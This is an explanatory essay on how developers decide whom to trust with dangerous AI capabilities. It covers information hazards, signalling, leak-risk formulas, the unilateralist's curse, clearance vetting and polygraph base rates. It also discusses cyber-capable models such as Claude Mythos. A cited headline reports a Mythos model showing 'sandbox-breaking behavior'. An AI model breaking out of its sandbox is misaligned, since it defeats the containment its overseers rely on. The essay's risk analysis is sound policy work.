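# Whom to trust with dangerous AI information: vetting people and institutions before sharing

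## What does it mean to trust a recipient of dangerous information?

Some AI research and models could do serious harm in the wrong hands, but the people who guard against that harm often need access to them. Whoever holds such material has to decide who else gets it. That decision rests largely on vetting, which means checking recipients' identity, history, motives and security before and throughout their access. AI companies now face a version of the problem governments have long faced in deciding whom to trust with nuclear secrets.

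Suppose a developer has built a model that finds software flaws human experts have missed, and three parties ask for it. A company that supplies hospitals with infusion pumps wants to check its own code. A foreign ministry wants to check the network that carries its diplomatic traffic. An independent researcher wants to look for flaws in free software that thousands of companies use. These are all good reasons, but an attacker would also give one of them.

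The model is dual use, meaning that the same ability can be used for defense or attack. Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it, and the work of finding it is the same. So the developer cannot learn whether sharing is safe by inspecting the model, because that depends on who has it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) supplied much of the vocabulary for this kind of problem. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either does harm itself or enables someone to do it. Specific data, such as the genome of a lethal pathogen, can be hazardous, and so can a general idea without details. Sometimes demonstrating that something is possible makes others more likely to copy it. Even published facts become more dangerous when someone draws attention to them, because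 this shortens an adversary's search through countless ways of doing harm. Bostrom catalogues these risks but does not weigh them against the benefits of knowing, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to share it.

Refusing to share can also reveal information. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices that something is being hidden may infer that it is valuable. A developer who turns the pump maker away for safety reasons reveals roughly how good the model is.

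### What the recipient gets

How much a sharer needs to trust a recipient depends heavily on the material being shared. The two most important properties are whether the sharer can monitor how the recipient uses it and whether the sharer can take it back.

| What changes hands | Can the sharer watch its use? | Can the sharer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| An idea, such as the thought that a certain kind of attack might work | No | No |
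| A research result, with its method and data | No, except through what the recipient publishes | No |
| An evaluation finding, such as a test showing that a model can break into a bank | No | No, though it matters less once the developer fixes the model |
| A list of unpatched flaws | Barely: an attack that exploits one may come to light | No, though each entry expires when users install a repair |
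| Hosted access to a model | Yes, if the developer keeps logs | Yes for future use, no for answers already given |
| Model weights | No, once they run on the recipient's machines | No |

Hosted access means that the model stays on the developer's computers and the recipient sends it questions over a network. It is the only option in the table that gives the sharer much control after the handover, so it is the natural basis for trusted access programmes, in which AI companies give vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. The control is still partial, because no one can revoke answers the recipient already has. If the developer closes the lone researcher's account on Tuesday, she still has the list of unpatched flaws she collected on Monday.

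Monitoring also has limits, because a defender and an attacker may type the same requests for a long time, and a log doesn't show why someone made a request. Some customers also insist on zero data retention, a setting under which the provider keeps no record of prompts and outputs, so the developer can't review them afterwards.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's involvement and make more copies, so sharing the weights means trusting the recipient permanently.

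A list of flaws goes out of date, but other information becomes more dangerous after it is shared. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish give the example of the smallpox genome in an essay on information hazards in biology. Publishing it online was not especially dangerous at the time, because nobody could yet build an organism from a digital sequence. Then DNA synthesis became cheap. A sharer who cannot take information back is trusting the recipient under future conditions that neither can foresee.

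### Four questions about the recipient

The political theorist Russell Hardin insists that trust has three parts, so that A trusts B to do X, although everyday speech often leaves out the X. In *Trust in Society*, a volume of essays by social scientists, Cook explains that you might trust a neighbour with your post and your cat but not with your child. We therefore can't answer "Is the pump maker trustworthy?" without specifying X. For hazardous information, X is usually to use the material for the agreed purpose and let nobody else have it.

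Alfano (2016) writes in *The topology of communities of trust* that lending someone a car means relying on their competence, goodwill and good sense. Sharing dangerous information requires all of that and more, because thieves and governments will go to greater lengths to get it than to get a car. There are four questions to ask about a recipient: does it mean well, is it competent, can it keep others from getting the information, and could anyone compel it to hand the information over?

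A recipient of dangerous information needs good motives, competence, security and freedom from outside pressure, and can have three of these while lacking the fourth. A security firm may have skilled staff, well-guarded computers and no government pressuring it, but an owner who plans to sell whatever the model finds to a spyware maker. A charity that runs rural clinics may have good intentions, a secure network and no outside pressure, but its only technician runs the model on a live system and knocks out the patient records. A professor may be honest, skilled and free from pressure, but store the results on a laboratory server whose password ten years of former students still know. A small firm abroad may have honest owners, expert engineers and secure computers, but be subject to a law that requires it to report every flaw it discovers to the security services.

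Because a single failure is enough, strength on one question does not make up for weakness on another. If a developer is 90 per cent confident of a good answer to each of the four questions, and treats them as independent, it should be only about 66 per cent confident that the recipient passes all four.

Crawford and colleagues give as much attention to careless recipients as to malicious ones. They also include people who do no harm directly but are likely to pass information on, even without ill will, such as a journalist whose job rewards publication or someone who habitually underestimates risks.

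Meaning well must also include abiding by decisions one thinks are mistaken. Crawford and colleagues describe a rabbit-killing virus that began spreading through New Zealand in 1997, after the government had refused to allow its use for pest control. The authorities believe that farmers smuggled it in and released it. The farmers presumably wished nobody harm, but they disagreed with the refusal and had the means to act on their own view.

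These questions raise different concerns about the three applicants. The pump maker's motives are the least worrying, since it wants to keep selling pumps and probably wants to stay on good terms with the developer. (Hardin's account of trust rests on reasons like these, with A trusting B because B has some interest in taking A's interests into account.) The doubts about the pump maker concern its competence and security. The ministry may have guarded buildings and carefully screened staff, but its state's intelligence service might want the same flaws for espionage, and the government could order the ministry to hand over the material within hours. The lone researcher may be the most skilled of the three, but she has no security or legal department, and the developer knows almost nothing about her motives.

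### Signs, and impostors who copy them

The sharer can't directly observe a recipient's motives or how a ministry will behave under pressure next year. They have to judge by signs such as a letterhead, a CV, an audit certificate, or a manner on a video call. Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta built their theory of trust, in the chapter "Trust in Signs", on this difficulty. As Cook sets it out, the truster's primary problem is whether this person will do X, and the secondary problem is whether to trust the signs used to judge that. Bacharach and Gambetta regard the secondary problem as the central one. An impostor who knows which signs lead to access has as much reason to display them as an honest applicant does.

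Signalling theory, a branch of game theory, gives a test for when a sign of trustworthiness is worth relying on. Let *b* be what an applicant gains by winning access, and *c* what that applicant gives up to show the sign. The sign separates honest applicants from impostors perfectly if *b* is greater than *c* for the honest and *c* is greater than *b* for impostors. What matters is how much more impostors have to give up than honest applicants do. If everybody gives up the same amount, the sign only selects those who want access most, and these may well be the impostors. Few real signs separate the two groups perfectly, so in practice the question is how many impostors can manage to show a given sign.

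Asking for a university email address places no burden on real staff, but an impostor can get one easily. Universities give addresses to many thousands of students, and a thief can steal or buy a working account. The address shows that someone has a connection with the institution or has taken over someone else's, but otherwise it doesn't help answer any of the four questions.

A professional certificate in computer security is decent evidence of competence but almost no evidence of motive. Candidates have to study, pay a fee and pass an examination. This is easier for skilled people, whatever their intentions, so a capable criminal can pass the same examination as a capable defender.

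Ten years of published work comes closer to the ideal. An honest researcher builds it up in the ordinary course of a career and needs no extra effort to show it. An impostor cannot fabricate it within a month, because colleagues have read, cited and argued with the real work over a decade. But an impostor could pose as the person who wrote the papers, so the record is only as reliable as the identity check that goes with it. The record is also little evidence of how well the researcher secures her laptop, and no evidence of whether someone could threaten her family.

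How well a sign of trustworthiness works also depends on how much an impostor would gain by faking it. Someone who would not sit an examination to get a discount on software might sit it to get a model that finds flaws in banking systems. A foreign intelligence service could have an officer spend ten years building a real career to obtain a model's weights. If a developer keeps the same entry requirements as its models become more capable, meeting those requirements therefore becomes weaker evidence of trustworthiness with each release.

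Demanding stronger proof of trustworthiness harms honest people too. Gambetta also studied how taxi drivers judge strangers who hail them, and in an interview published by Social Science Space he described New York drivers, including Black drivers, who would not pick up young Black people. An honest passenger could in principle prove good faith, but doing so was too burdensome and complicated to be worthwhile. Requiring ten years of publications shuts out a gifted 24-year-old in much the same way. Honest people who cannot meet the requirement do not apply, so the developer never finds out what it lost.

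Impostors and checkers also respond to each other. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models this as a game and reaches a surprising result: in equilibrium, the amount of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, and not on how badly the mimics want to succeed. A stripped-down version, simpler than the paper's own model, shows how that can be. Say a check costs *k* and exposes an impostor with probability *d*, and an impostor who gets through does damage *L*. If a share *m* of applicants are impostors, the average check saves *m* × *d* × *L*. Checking is worth the money only when that exceeds *k*. When impostors are rarer than this, checkers relax and impostors return; when they are commoner, checkers bear down and impostors stay away. The two sides settle at

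*m* = *k* / (*d* × *L*).

If a check costs $1,000 and catches half of all impostors, and an impostor would do $1 million in damage, the formula gives one impostor in every 500 applicants. If the damage rises to $100 million, the share falls to one in 50,000. The share does not depend on what the impostor stands to gain.

That is encouraging for anyone who guards something very dangerous, provided the check is reasonably accurate and impostors have something to lose. The second condition is less certain. If an intelligence service loses nothing when its false applicants are exposed, it will keep sending them however often the developer checks, and a check that catches half of them will still admit the rest.

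### Need to know

A recipient who passes every test still need not receive everything. Governments apply this principle to classified information. A security clearance is a formal decision that a person may receive such information, but under the rule called need to know, even a cleared person receives only what a particular task requires. The sociologist Carol Heimer, whose argument Cook also summarises, holds that people can handle a problem of trust either by reducing their uncertainty about the other party, as vetting does, or by reducing their own vulnerability, as need to know does. Need to know still limits vulnerability when vetting has failed. It also makes signs of trustworthiness more reliable, because an impostor has less reason to fake them when doing so wins less access.

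Under this rule, the pump maker needs to know the flaws in its own pumps but doesn't need the model. The developer could run the model on the pump code and send back the results, though the pump maker would then have to trust the developer with its code, which it may not like. The same thinking can limit sharing among researchers to one person. Crawford and colleagues note that telling a single key researcher sometimes secures nearly all the benefit of a dangerous idea while avoiding most of the risk.

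They also describe the drawbacks of narrow sharing. People who see only their own part of a project may not notice that the whole is harmful, and outsiders cannot object to work they never hear about. In the early 1970s a graduate student mentioned to other students that her laboratory might use a virus to carry bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. A scientist named Pollack then reminded her supervisor that this virus causes tumours in small animals, a danger the laboratory had not fully thought through. A strict need-to-know rule would have prevented that conversation.

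The rule also assumes that the task has clear limits. The lone researcher proposes to look wherever flaws might be, in software that nobody in particular owns, so neither she nor the developer can say in advance what she needs. Limiting her access to one program would make her safer to trust, but it would also remove most of the reason for asking her.

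## When is one more recipient worth the risk?

Vetting never removes all doubt, so a developer who has vetted an applicant still has to decide whether to accept the doubt that remains. A simple rule compares the good the applicant would do with the harm a leak would do. Let *B* be the expected benefit of adding the recipient, *p* the probability that the material leaks through that recipient, *H* the harm from a leak, and *s* the chance that the material would otherwise have stayed out of the wrong hands. The developer should add the recipient if

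*B* > *p* × *H* × *s*.

Suppose the pump maker would use the flaw-finding model to prevent $2 million of damage, a leak would cost $500 million, and attackers have an even chance of getting an equivalent model anyway. If the pump maker has a 2 per cent chance of leaking, the expected cost is $5 million and the developer should refuse. At 0.2 per cent, the expected cost is $500,000 and the developer should agree. The figures are invented, but they show why the developer needs to know *p* to better than a factor of ten.

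*B* covers only what the recipient gains over the next best arrangement. If the pump maker could manage with the results alone, *B* is the extra value of having the model, which may be small. *p* covers theft, carelessness, legal compulsion, deliberate sharing with others and misuse by the recipient's staff, over the whole time the material stays dangerous.

The other two quantities closely resemble two terms in a reading guide by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the far future. "Potency" is the size of the effect that information could have, and "counterfactual rarity" is how few other people have the information or soon will. When potency is high but rarity is low, the guide recommends controlling what people do with the information, since secrecy will achieve little.

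A developer can estimate *B* from a trial on a sample of the applicant's code, and *s* by testing what rival models can do. *H* is much harder to estimate, because nobody has a record of past disasters to average. But *H* and *s* are roughly the same for everyone who applies for the same material, so the developer can rank applicants by *B* divided by *p* without knowing *H* or *s*. It needs *H* only to decide how far down the list to share.

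Experience puts only a loose upper limit on *p*. If 200 recipients had no leaks in a year, each could still have a 1.5 per cent annual chance of leaking, because at that rate a year without leaks would happen about one time in twenty. The developer may also have missed a leak.

### How risk grows with the number of recipients

If each of *n* recipients has the same chance *p* of leaking in a year, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

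1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The expression in brackets is the chance that one recipient keeps the secret, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all of them do. With two invented values of *p*, the results are:

| Recipients | Chance of a leak in a year if *p* is 2% | Chance of a leak in a year if *p* is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 33% |

A recipient who looks very safe alone can therefore belong to a circle that will almost certainly leak.

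It is often wrong to assume that recipients' risks are independent, because recipients may share a supplier. Suppose they all keep the material with one cloud host that has a 5 per cent chance of a breach each year, and each recipient adds a 0.2 per cent risk of its own. The annual risk is then 5.2 per cent with one recipient and 14 per cent with 50. In a small circle, most of the risk comes from the host, and vetting the recipients more carefully does not reduce that part. A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 50 recipients who share a host provide only one observation of that host's security.

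The formula can also overstate the chance of a leak. If each recipient's 2 per cent risk comes entirely from the shared host, the chance of a leak across 50 recipients is still 2 per cent, not the 64 per cent the formula gives. But a breach of that host would expose whatever all 50 have stored there, which could include 50 separate lists of unpatched flaws.

Applicants often argue that the material is already widely shared, so one more recipient can't matter much. The arithmetic partly supports them. If each recipient independently has a probability *p* of leaking the material, and *n* recipients already have it, a new one adds *p* × (1 − *p*)^*n* to the risk of a leak, because it makes a difference only if none of the others leaks. With *p* at 2 per cent, the first recipient adds 2 percentage points of risk, the 51st adds 0.7 and the 201st adds less than 0.04.

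But a developer who accepts this argument every time can end up with a programme that was never worth running. The earlier figures were $2 million in benefit per recipient and $500 million in harm from a leak. If attackers can't get the model elsewhere, the first recipient fails the test because they add $10 million in expected harm. Every recipient from the 81st onwards passes, because the circle is by then so likely to leak anyway that each one adds less than $2 million in expected harm. Yet 200 recipients together bring $400 million in benefit and $491 million in expected harm. The developer has to apply the rule to the whole circle it expects to end up with, as well as to each applicant.

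If extended to more recipients, the same arithmetic would have the programme break even at about 250, because it assigns no harm to a second leak. But a second leak is rarely harmless, since a leak to one intelligence service does not put the material in the hands of every criminal. Nonlinear's guide includes the reply that a typical criminal is no mastermind and may pick up from others an idea he would never have had himself. Its example is the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had long been feasible but started happening all at once after publicity. Material therefore counts as already shared only if it has been shared with the people the developer is worried about.

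### How long do secrets last?

Everything above depends on *p*, and the best-known attempt to measure something like it comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know whether a faked moon landing, say, could have stayed secret. If *N* people know a secret and each has a chance *r* of exposing it in a year, his model gives the probability of exposure within *t* years as

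*L* = 1 − e^(−*t* × *φ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*.

Here *φ* is the same leak formula, applied to people instead of organisations. Grimes treats it as the expected number of leaks per year, and assumes that leaks occur independently and that one is enough to expose the secret.

He estimated *r* from three real secrets that insiders exposed. He assumed that each secret's chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time it came out, and calculated *r* from that.

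| Secret | People involved, at most | Years until exposure | Estimated chance of a leak per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

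At the lowest of these rates, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5 per cent chance of exposure, and about 1,250 could keep it for ten. The five-year limit falls to 42 people at the highest rate.

These rates are per person, so a developer has to convert them before applying them to organisations. If 500 of a recipient's employees can see the material, the chance of a leak in a year is 0.2 per cent at the lowest rate and about 12 per cent at the highest. Both invented values of *p* in the earlier table fall inside that range, but the range is far too wide to show whether the developer should admit the pump maker.

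Within days, a reader using the name nmrqip posted a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), pointing out that Grimes had put a changing leak rate into a formula that assumes a fixed one. For secrets whose keepers gradually die, his curves showed the probability of exposure rising and later falling, as though an exposed secret could become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing rate over time. His main conclusions did not change because they assumed a constant number of people.

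Other critics in the same thread had a more serious complaint. One of the three estimates is more than 50 times as large as either of the others, and Martin Robbins argued that nobody could derive a general leak rate from them. Richard Tol, an economist, added that the mathematics was standard and the observations were too few to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the paper's editor, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

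The corrected formula still has another oddity. Because *φ* is a probability, the expected number of leaks per unit of time can never exceed one. If time is counted in years, even a secret known to everyone on Earth would take three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counted in weeks and found that a plot involving 887,000 drug company employees would reach that level in 45 weeks. With the same workforce and leak rate, counting in years gives about three years. The choice of unit hardly matters for a few hundred people, but it is a good reason not to rely on the model's results for large groups.

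The choice of cases is a bigger problem for a developer. Grimes acknowledges that using only exposed secrets may make the leak rate look too high, since secrets that were kept never enter the data. He also deliberately overcounted the people who knew, for instance by including all of the agency's staff, which makes the rate look too low. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The people in his cases were also exposing what they saw as wrongdoing. An engineer at the pump maker has no such reason to leak a list of flaws, although criminals might pay for it.

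### When every recipient means well

Recipients can also disclose information because they sincerely believe the world should have it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses what happens when several people can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous finding. Each wants only the common good and judges for themselves whether the step would serve it. Since any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. The more people there are, the more likely the most optimistic one is to be badly wrong.

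In their model, an action has a true value, and each judge perceives that value plus a random error. Suppose releasing a finding has a true value of minus one, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. A judge releases the finding only if their error is greater than one, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of five judges releases it is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58 per cent, even though none of them is selfish or biased.

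Bostrom and colleagues recount that in the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen not to reveal it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the magazine was wrong. They are more critical of Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, believing they could do little harm.

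The curse also applies in reverse when any one person can block a step. If a developer gives each of five reviewers a veto over new recipients, then under the same assumptions at least one reviewer will veto an applicant whose admission would bring a net benefit of one unit 58 per cent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. One is for the judges to pool their evidence and reasoning, although with hazardous information this may itself be the disclosure they are trying to avoid. Another is for each judge to correct for the likelihood that they are the optimist, as a sensible bidder at an auction lowers a bid because the winner has usually overestimated the prize. Under the paper's assumptions, four judges should each release the finding only if they estimate the value of doing so at more than one unit, instead of more than zero, which reduces the chance that they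 release the harmful finding from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent.

The third remedy is for judges to keep their own opinions but let the group decide, by following an existing law or custom, by voting, or by imagining how a vote would go. In the example, a majority vote cuts the chance of release from 58 per cent to 3 per cent, because at least three of the five judges would have to make the same large mistake. Even an arbitrary rule that the tallest judge decides would cut it to 16 per cent.

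A later essay, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse depends on judges being naive. A thoughtful judge would reason that their choice to publish matters only if nobody else publishes, and that if nobody else does, the others probably think it's a bad idea. But if everyone reasons like this and stays silent, their silence no longer reveals what they think. The essay's solution is for judges who favour publication to publish only some of the time. With 15 judges whose impressions are right 75 per cent of the time, each judge who favours publication should publish about 15 per cent of the time. This lowers the chance that they publish something harmful from 99 per cent to about 43 per cent, which is still high. The essay concludes that a majority vote works far better.

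The main objection to deferring to the group is that it can suppress justified warnings. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity, but they reply that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that the vote could include people outside the group. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them.

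Many people see the three leaks that Grimes's model counts as failures of secrecy as public services, which makes the objection harder to dismiss. At the FBI, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about unsound forensic tests before he exposed them. A vote among the people who already knew would probably have kept the secret, since many of them had reason to fear its exposure. Deferring to the group makes sense when its members differ only in their honest estimates, but not when they share an interest in silence. A developer that asks recipients not to publish on their own judgment should therefore give them someone outside the group to whom they can take concerns.

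### The value of a head start

Restricted access helps a small circle of defenders only until others have the same capability. Suppose the model finds 60 flaws in the pump maker's code, and the company can repair five a month. If attackers get an equivalent model after 12 months, the pump maker can repair all 60 first. If they get one after six months, it can repair only 30, or 15 if the developer spends three of those months on vetting. A leak also does less harm as that date approaches, because attackers gain less from stealing something they will soon have anyway. Giving access late to a company that repairs slowly may therefore bring almost no benefit while still adding some risk.

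The AI company Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In April 2026 it gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing, which began with about 50 partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that within 6 to 12 months many other AI companies would have models of the same class, and could release them without safeguards against misuse. By the time it was published, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and repairing them.

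Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the most direct threat to the head start. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

Then in August, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, another open-weight model. The Straits Times reports in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that Anthropic found GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. The release came only about four months after the first Glasswing partners got access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind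 the leading American systems.

Other tests show a wider gap. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2. GLM-5.3 itself completed only three of 13 long, multi-stage attacks set by the security firm Irregular, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. But in a November test described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, two open-weight Chinese models matched or beat five American ones at finding flaws planted in web applications. That test included no Anthropic model, so it doesn't show whether either Chinese model has caught up with Mythos.

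Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months points to a date between December 2026 and June 2027, so it is too early to judge. At least one freely available model came close to the best closed models at writing attacks on individual flaws well before that period began, but the best closed models still seem to be ahead on longer attacks. A developer planning a head start now would be safer counting on four to seven months than on twelve.

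The arrival of equivalent models helps defenders as well as attackers. In *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*, Metz describes how the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the live networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Once such models are available, a defender whom the developer turned away can start work without permission. The refusal has delayed that defender by a few months, which matters most to organisations that repair their software quickly.

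A developer can also renew the head start by building a better model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to approved users in November. In Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, says that each round of work with successive Claude models left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Even so, the new model roughly doubled its predecessor's results on Mozilla's measures of bug discovery. Mozilla has benefited from several short head starts, and would have missed the latest one if Anthropic had given it access only for the first round.

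## How well does vetting of individuals work?

A developer vets people to lower *p*, the chance that a recipient leaks the material. Governments have vetted people for much longer than AI companies have, and the United States has published enough about its rules and failures to show which risks vetting catches. That evidence comes mostly from people who passed vetting, and nobody can count the spies who never applied for fear that the checks would expose them.

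### How a US security clearance works

People can apply for a US security clearance only if a government agency or an approved contractor sponsors them for a job that requires access to classified information. This requirement applies the need-to-know principle before any checking starts, and it limits how many people the government has to check. Sponsorship is weak evidence about the applicant, since it shows only that an employer wants to hire them.

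The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drugs, arrests and mental health. The form identifies people who admit to something serious. It also puts the applicant's account in writing, so investigators can check it and a deliberate lie is a crime. But applicants can leave out anything they think nobody else will mention. James Clark had been spying for ten years when he applied for a clearance in 1986. He concealed his two decades in radical and communist groups and received the clearance, which the Army reaffirmed in 1992.

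Investigators compare the applicant's answers with criminal, credit and employment records. For the higher levels, they also interview the applicant and people who know them. This works well for anything that leaves a record or a witness, such as a conviction, an unpaid loan or an invented degree, but badly for intentions the applicant has never acted on or discussed.

An official called an adjudicator then decides. The Security Executive Agent's *SEAD 4* sets the same criteria for everyone who needs new or continued access to classified information. Its 13 guidelines cover matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and criminal conduct. A problem under one guideline doesn't necessarily disqualify someone. According to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), adjudicators must weigh all the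 reliable information about a person, favourable and unfavourable, and decide whether that person is "an acceptable security risk". So even a correct decision leaves some risk, and two careful adjudicators could disagree about the same file.

An applicant who is turned down can see the reasons and contest them. For employees of defence contractors, the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992) sets the rules for this process, and an administrative judge can hear the case. Appeals correct only wrongful refusals, because a spy who has been wrongly approved has no reason to appeal.

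For decades the government reinvestigated people with top-level clearances about every five years, and others every ten or fifteen. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, was selling documents to Soviet and East German intelligence when he passed two of these reinvestigations, even though he lived lavishly and gave conflicting explanations for it. The Defense Department has since replaced them with continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial, travel and terrorism records year-round. By late 2021 it had enrolled its whole cleared workforce, about 3.6 million people. Security officials can now learn of an arrest within days, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

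Computers can find only what somebody has recorded, so the system also depends on people reporting things about themselves. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lists a directive on this duty, and others on polygraph tests and social media. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how easily Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer working as a contractor in Hawaii, evaded this duty. He held one of the highest clearances and had to disclose his contacts with foreigners. He began an affair with a Chinese graduate student, gave her classified information about nuclear war plans and missile defence, and changed her name to a man's on his disclosure forms.

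Britain uses similar methods, arranged in levels. The baseline check confirms a person's identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions. A Counter-Terrorist Check adds a search of security records. A Security Check, for people who regularly see secret material, also covers credit history. Developed Vetting, for people with frequent unsupervised access to top secret material, adds a long personal interview, a close examination of finances and interviews with referees. Even this level depends heavily on what applicants and their acquaintances choose to reveal.

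### Why most people who fail a test are innocent

Some US agencies also use the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed 57 studies of polygraph accuracy. When examiners asked about a specific event, such as a mock theft, they could tell lies from truth much better than chance, though far from perfectly. Screening is harder because examiners have no specific event to ask about. An honest employee may be unsure whether a careless remark at dinner years ago counts as revealing classified information, and may look nervous when answering.

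The council worked through an example that applies to any screening test. In it, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, so the base rate, the share of untrustworthy people among those screened, is one in 1,000. The council assumed a more accurate polygraph than the research supports. Given one spy and one loyal employee at random, it would rate the spy as more deceptive 90 per cent of the time. The examiner can set the test to flag more people or fewer.

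| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of flagged people who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

The last row follows from the others. On the sensitive setting, 8 of the 1,606 flagged people are spies, or about one in 200. On the strict setting it is 2 out of 41, or about one in 20. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of spies that the test flags and *f* is the share of loyal people it flags, then the share of flagged people who are spies is

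*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

On the sensitive setting, the test detects 80 per cent of spies (*d*) and wrongly flags 16 per cent of loyal employees (*f*). Because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy, it flags 1,598 loyal employees and only 8 spies. For half the flagged people to be spies, it would have to flag only 8 loyal employees.

Passing the strict test is hardly more informative. An employee's chance of being a spy is one in 1,000 before the test and about one in 1,245 after passing it. A security officer who relaxed other precautions because everyone had passed would make a serious mistake, and the council warned about this overconfidence.

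Real spies are probably much rarer than one in 1,000. Researchers have identified 35 Americans who were spying or trying to spy in 1985, the peak year, when about 4.3 million people held Defense Department clearances. Some of the 35 had no clearance, and others surely remain undiscovered. If the true rate among cleared staff were one in 100,000, only about one in 20,000 people flagged on the sensitive setting would be a spy.

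The same arithmetic applies to a personality questionnaire, an interviewer's hunch, or software that looks for odd behaviour on a company network. Flags can be correct much more often when the base rate is higher. If one in ten strangers applying for a flaw-finding model were an impostor, 36 per cent of the people flagged by a test with the same error rates would be impostors. A check that is nearly useless on a company's own staff could therefore be worth using on unknown applicants.

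Doctors often screen with imperfect tests too, but only occasionally for conditions this rare. When they do, either the test is far more accurate than the polygraph seems to be, or they can follow up a positive result with a more accurate test. The council found no such follow-up for the polygraph. It advised agencies that used the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. It also warned that trained spies might learn to beat the test.

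The council thought it likely that the polygraph still deters some spies from applying and frightens others into confessing, though this depends on people believing the test works, whether or not it does. Congress told the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, to rethink its polygraph programme in light of the study. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* still listed options ranging from expanding the screening to abolishing it.

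### People who change after they are cleared

Even a perfect lie detector would not catch someone who sincerely intends to be loyal and changes their mind later. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Herbig's study for the US government's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). The study uses newspapers, books and other public sources to examine 209 Americans who committed or attempted espionage or related offences, and groups them by when their offences began.

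| Began spying | Offenders | Aged 40 or over at the start | No clearance while spying | Money was a motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 24% | 18% | 41% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 24% | 28% | 45% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 51% | 43% | 28% |

Money was still the most common motive in the latest group, followed by divided loyalties at 22 per cent. But 68 per cent of the group were not paid, and 60 per cent had volunteered. An investigator who looked only for people in debt or paid by a foreign service would have missed many of them.

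An earlier edition, based on 150 cases, concluded that "very few people" apply for access to classified information intending to commit espionage (quoted in History News Network's *Changing Profile of Spies on America*). The 2002 edition recommended putting more effort into reassessing experienced staff and less into screening newcomers.

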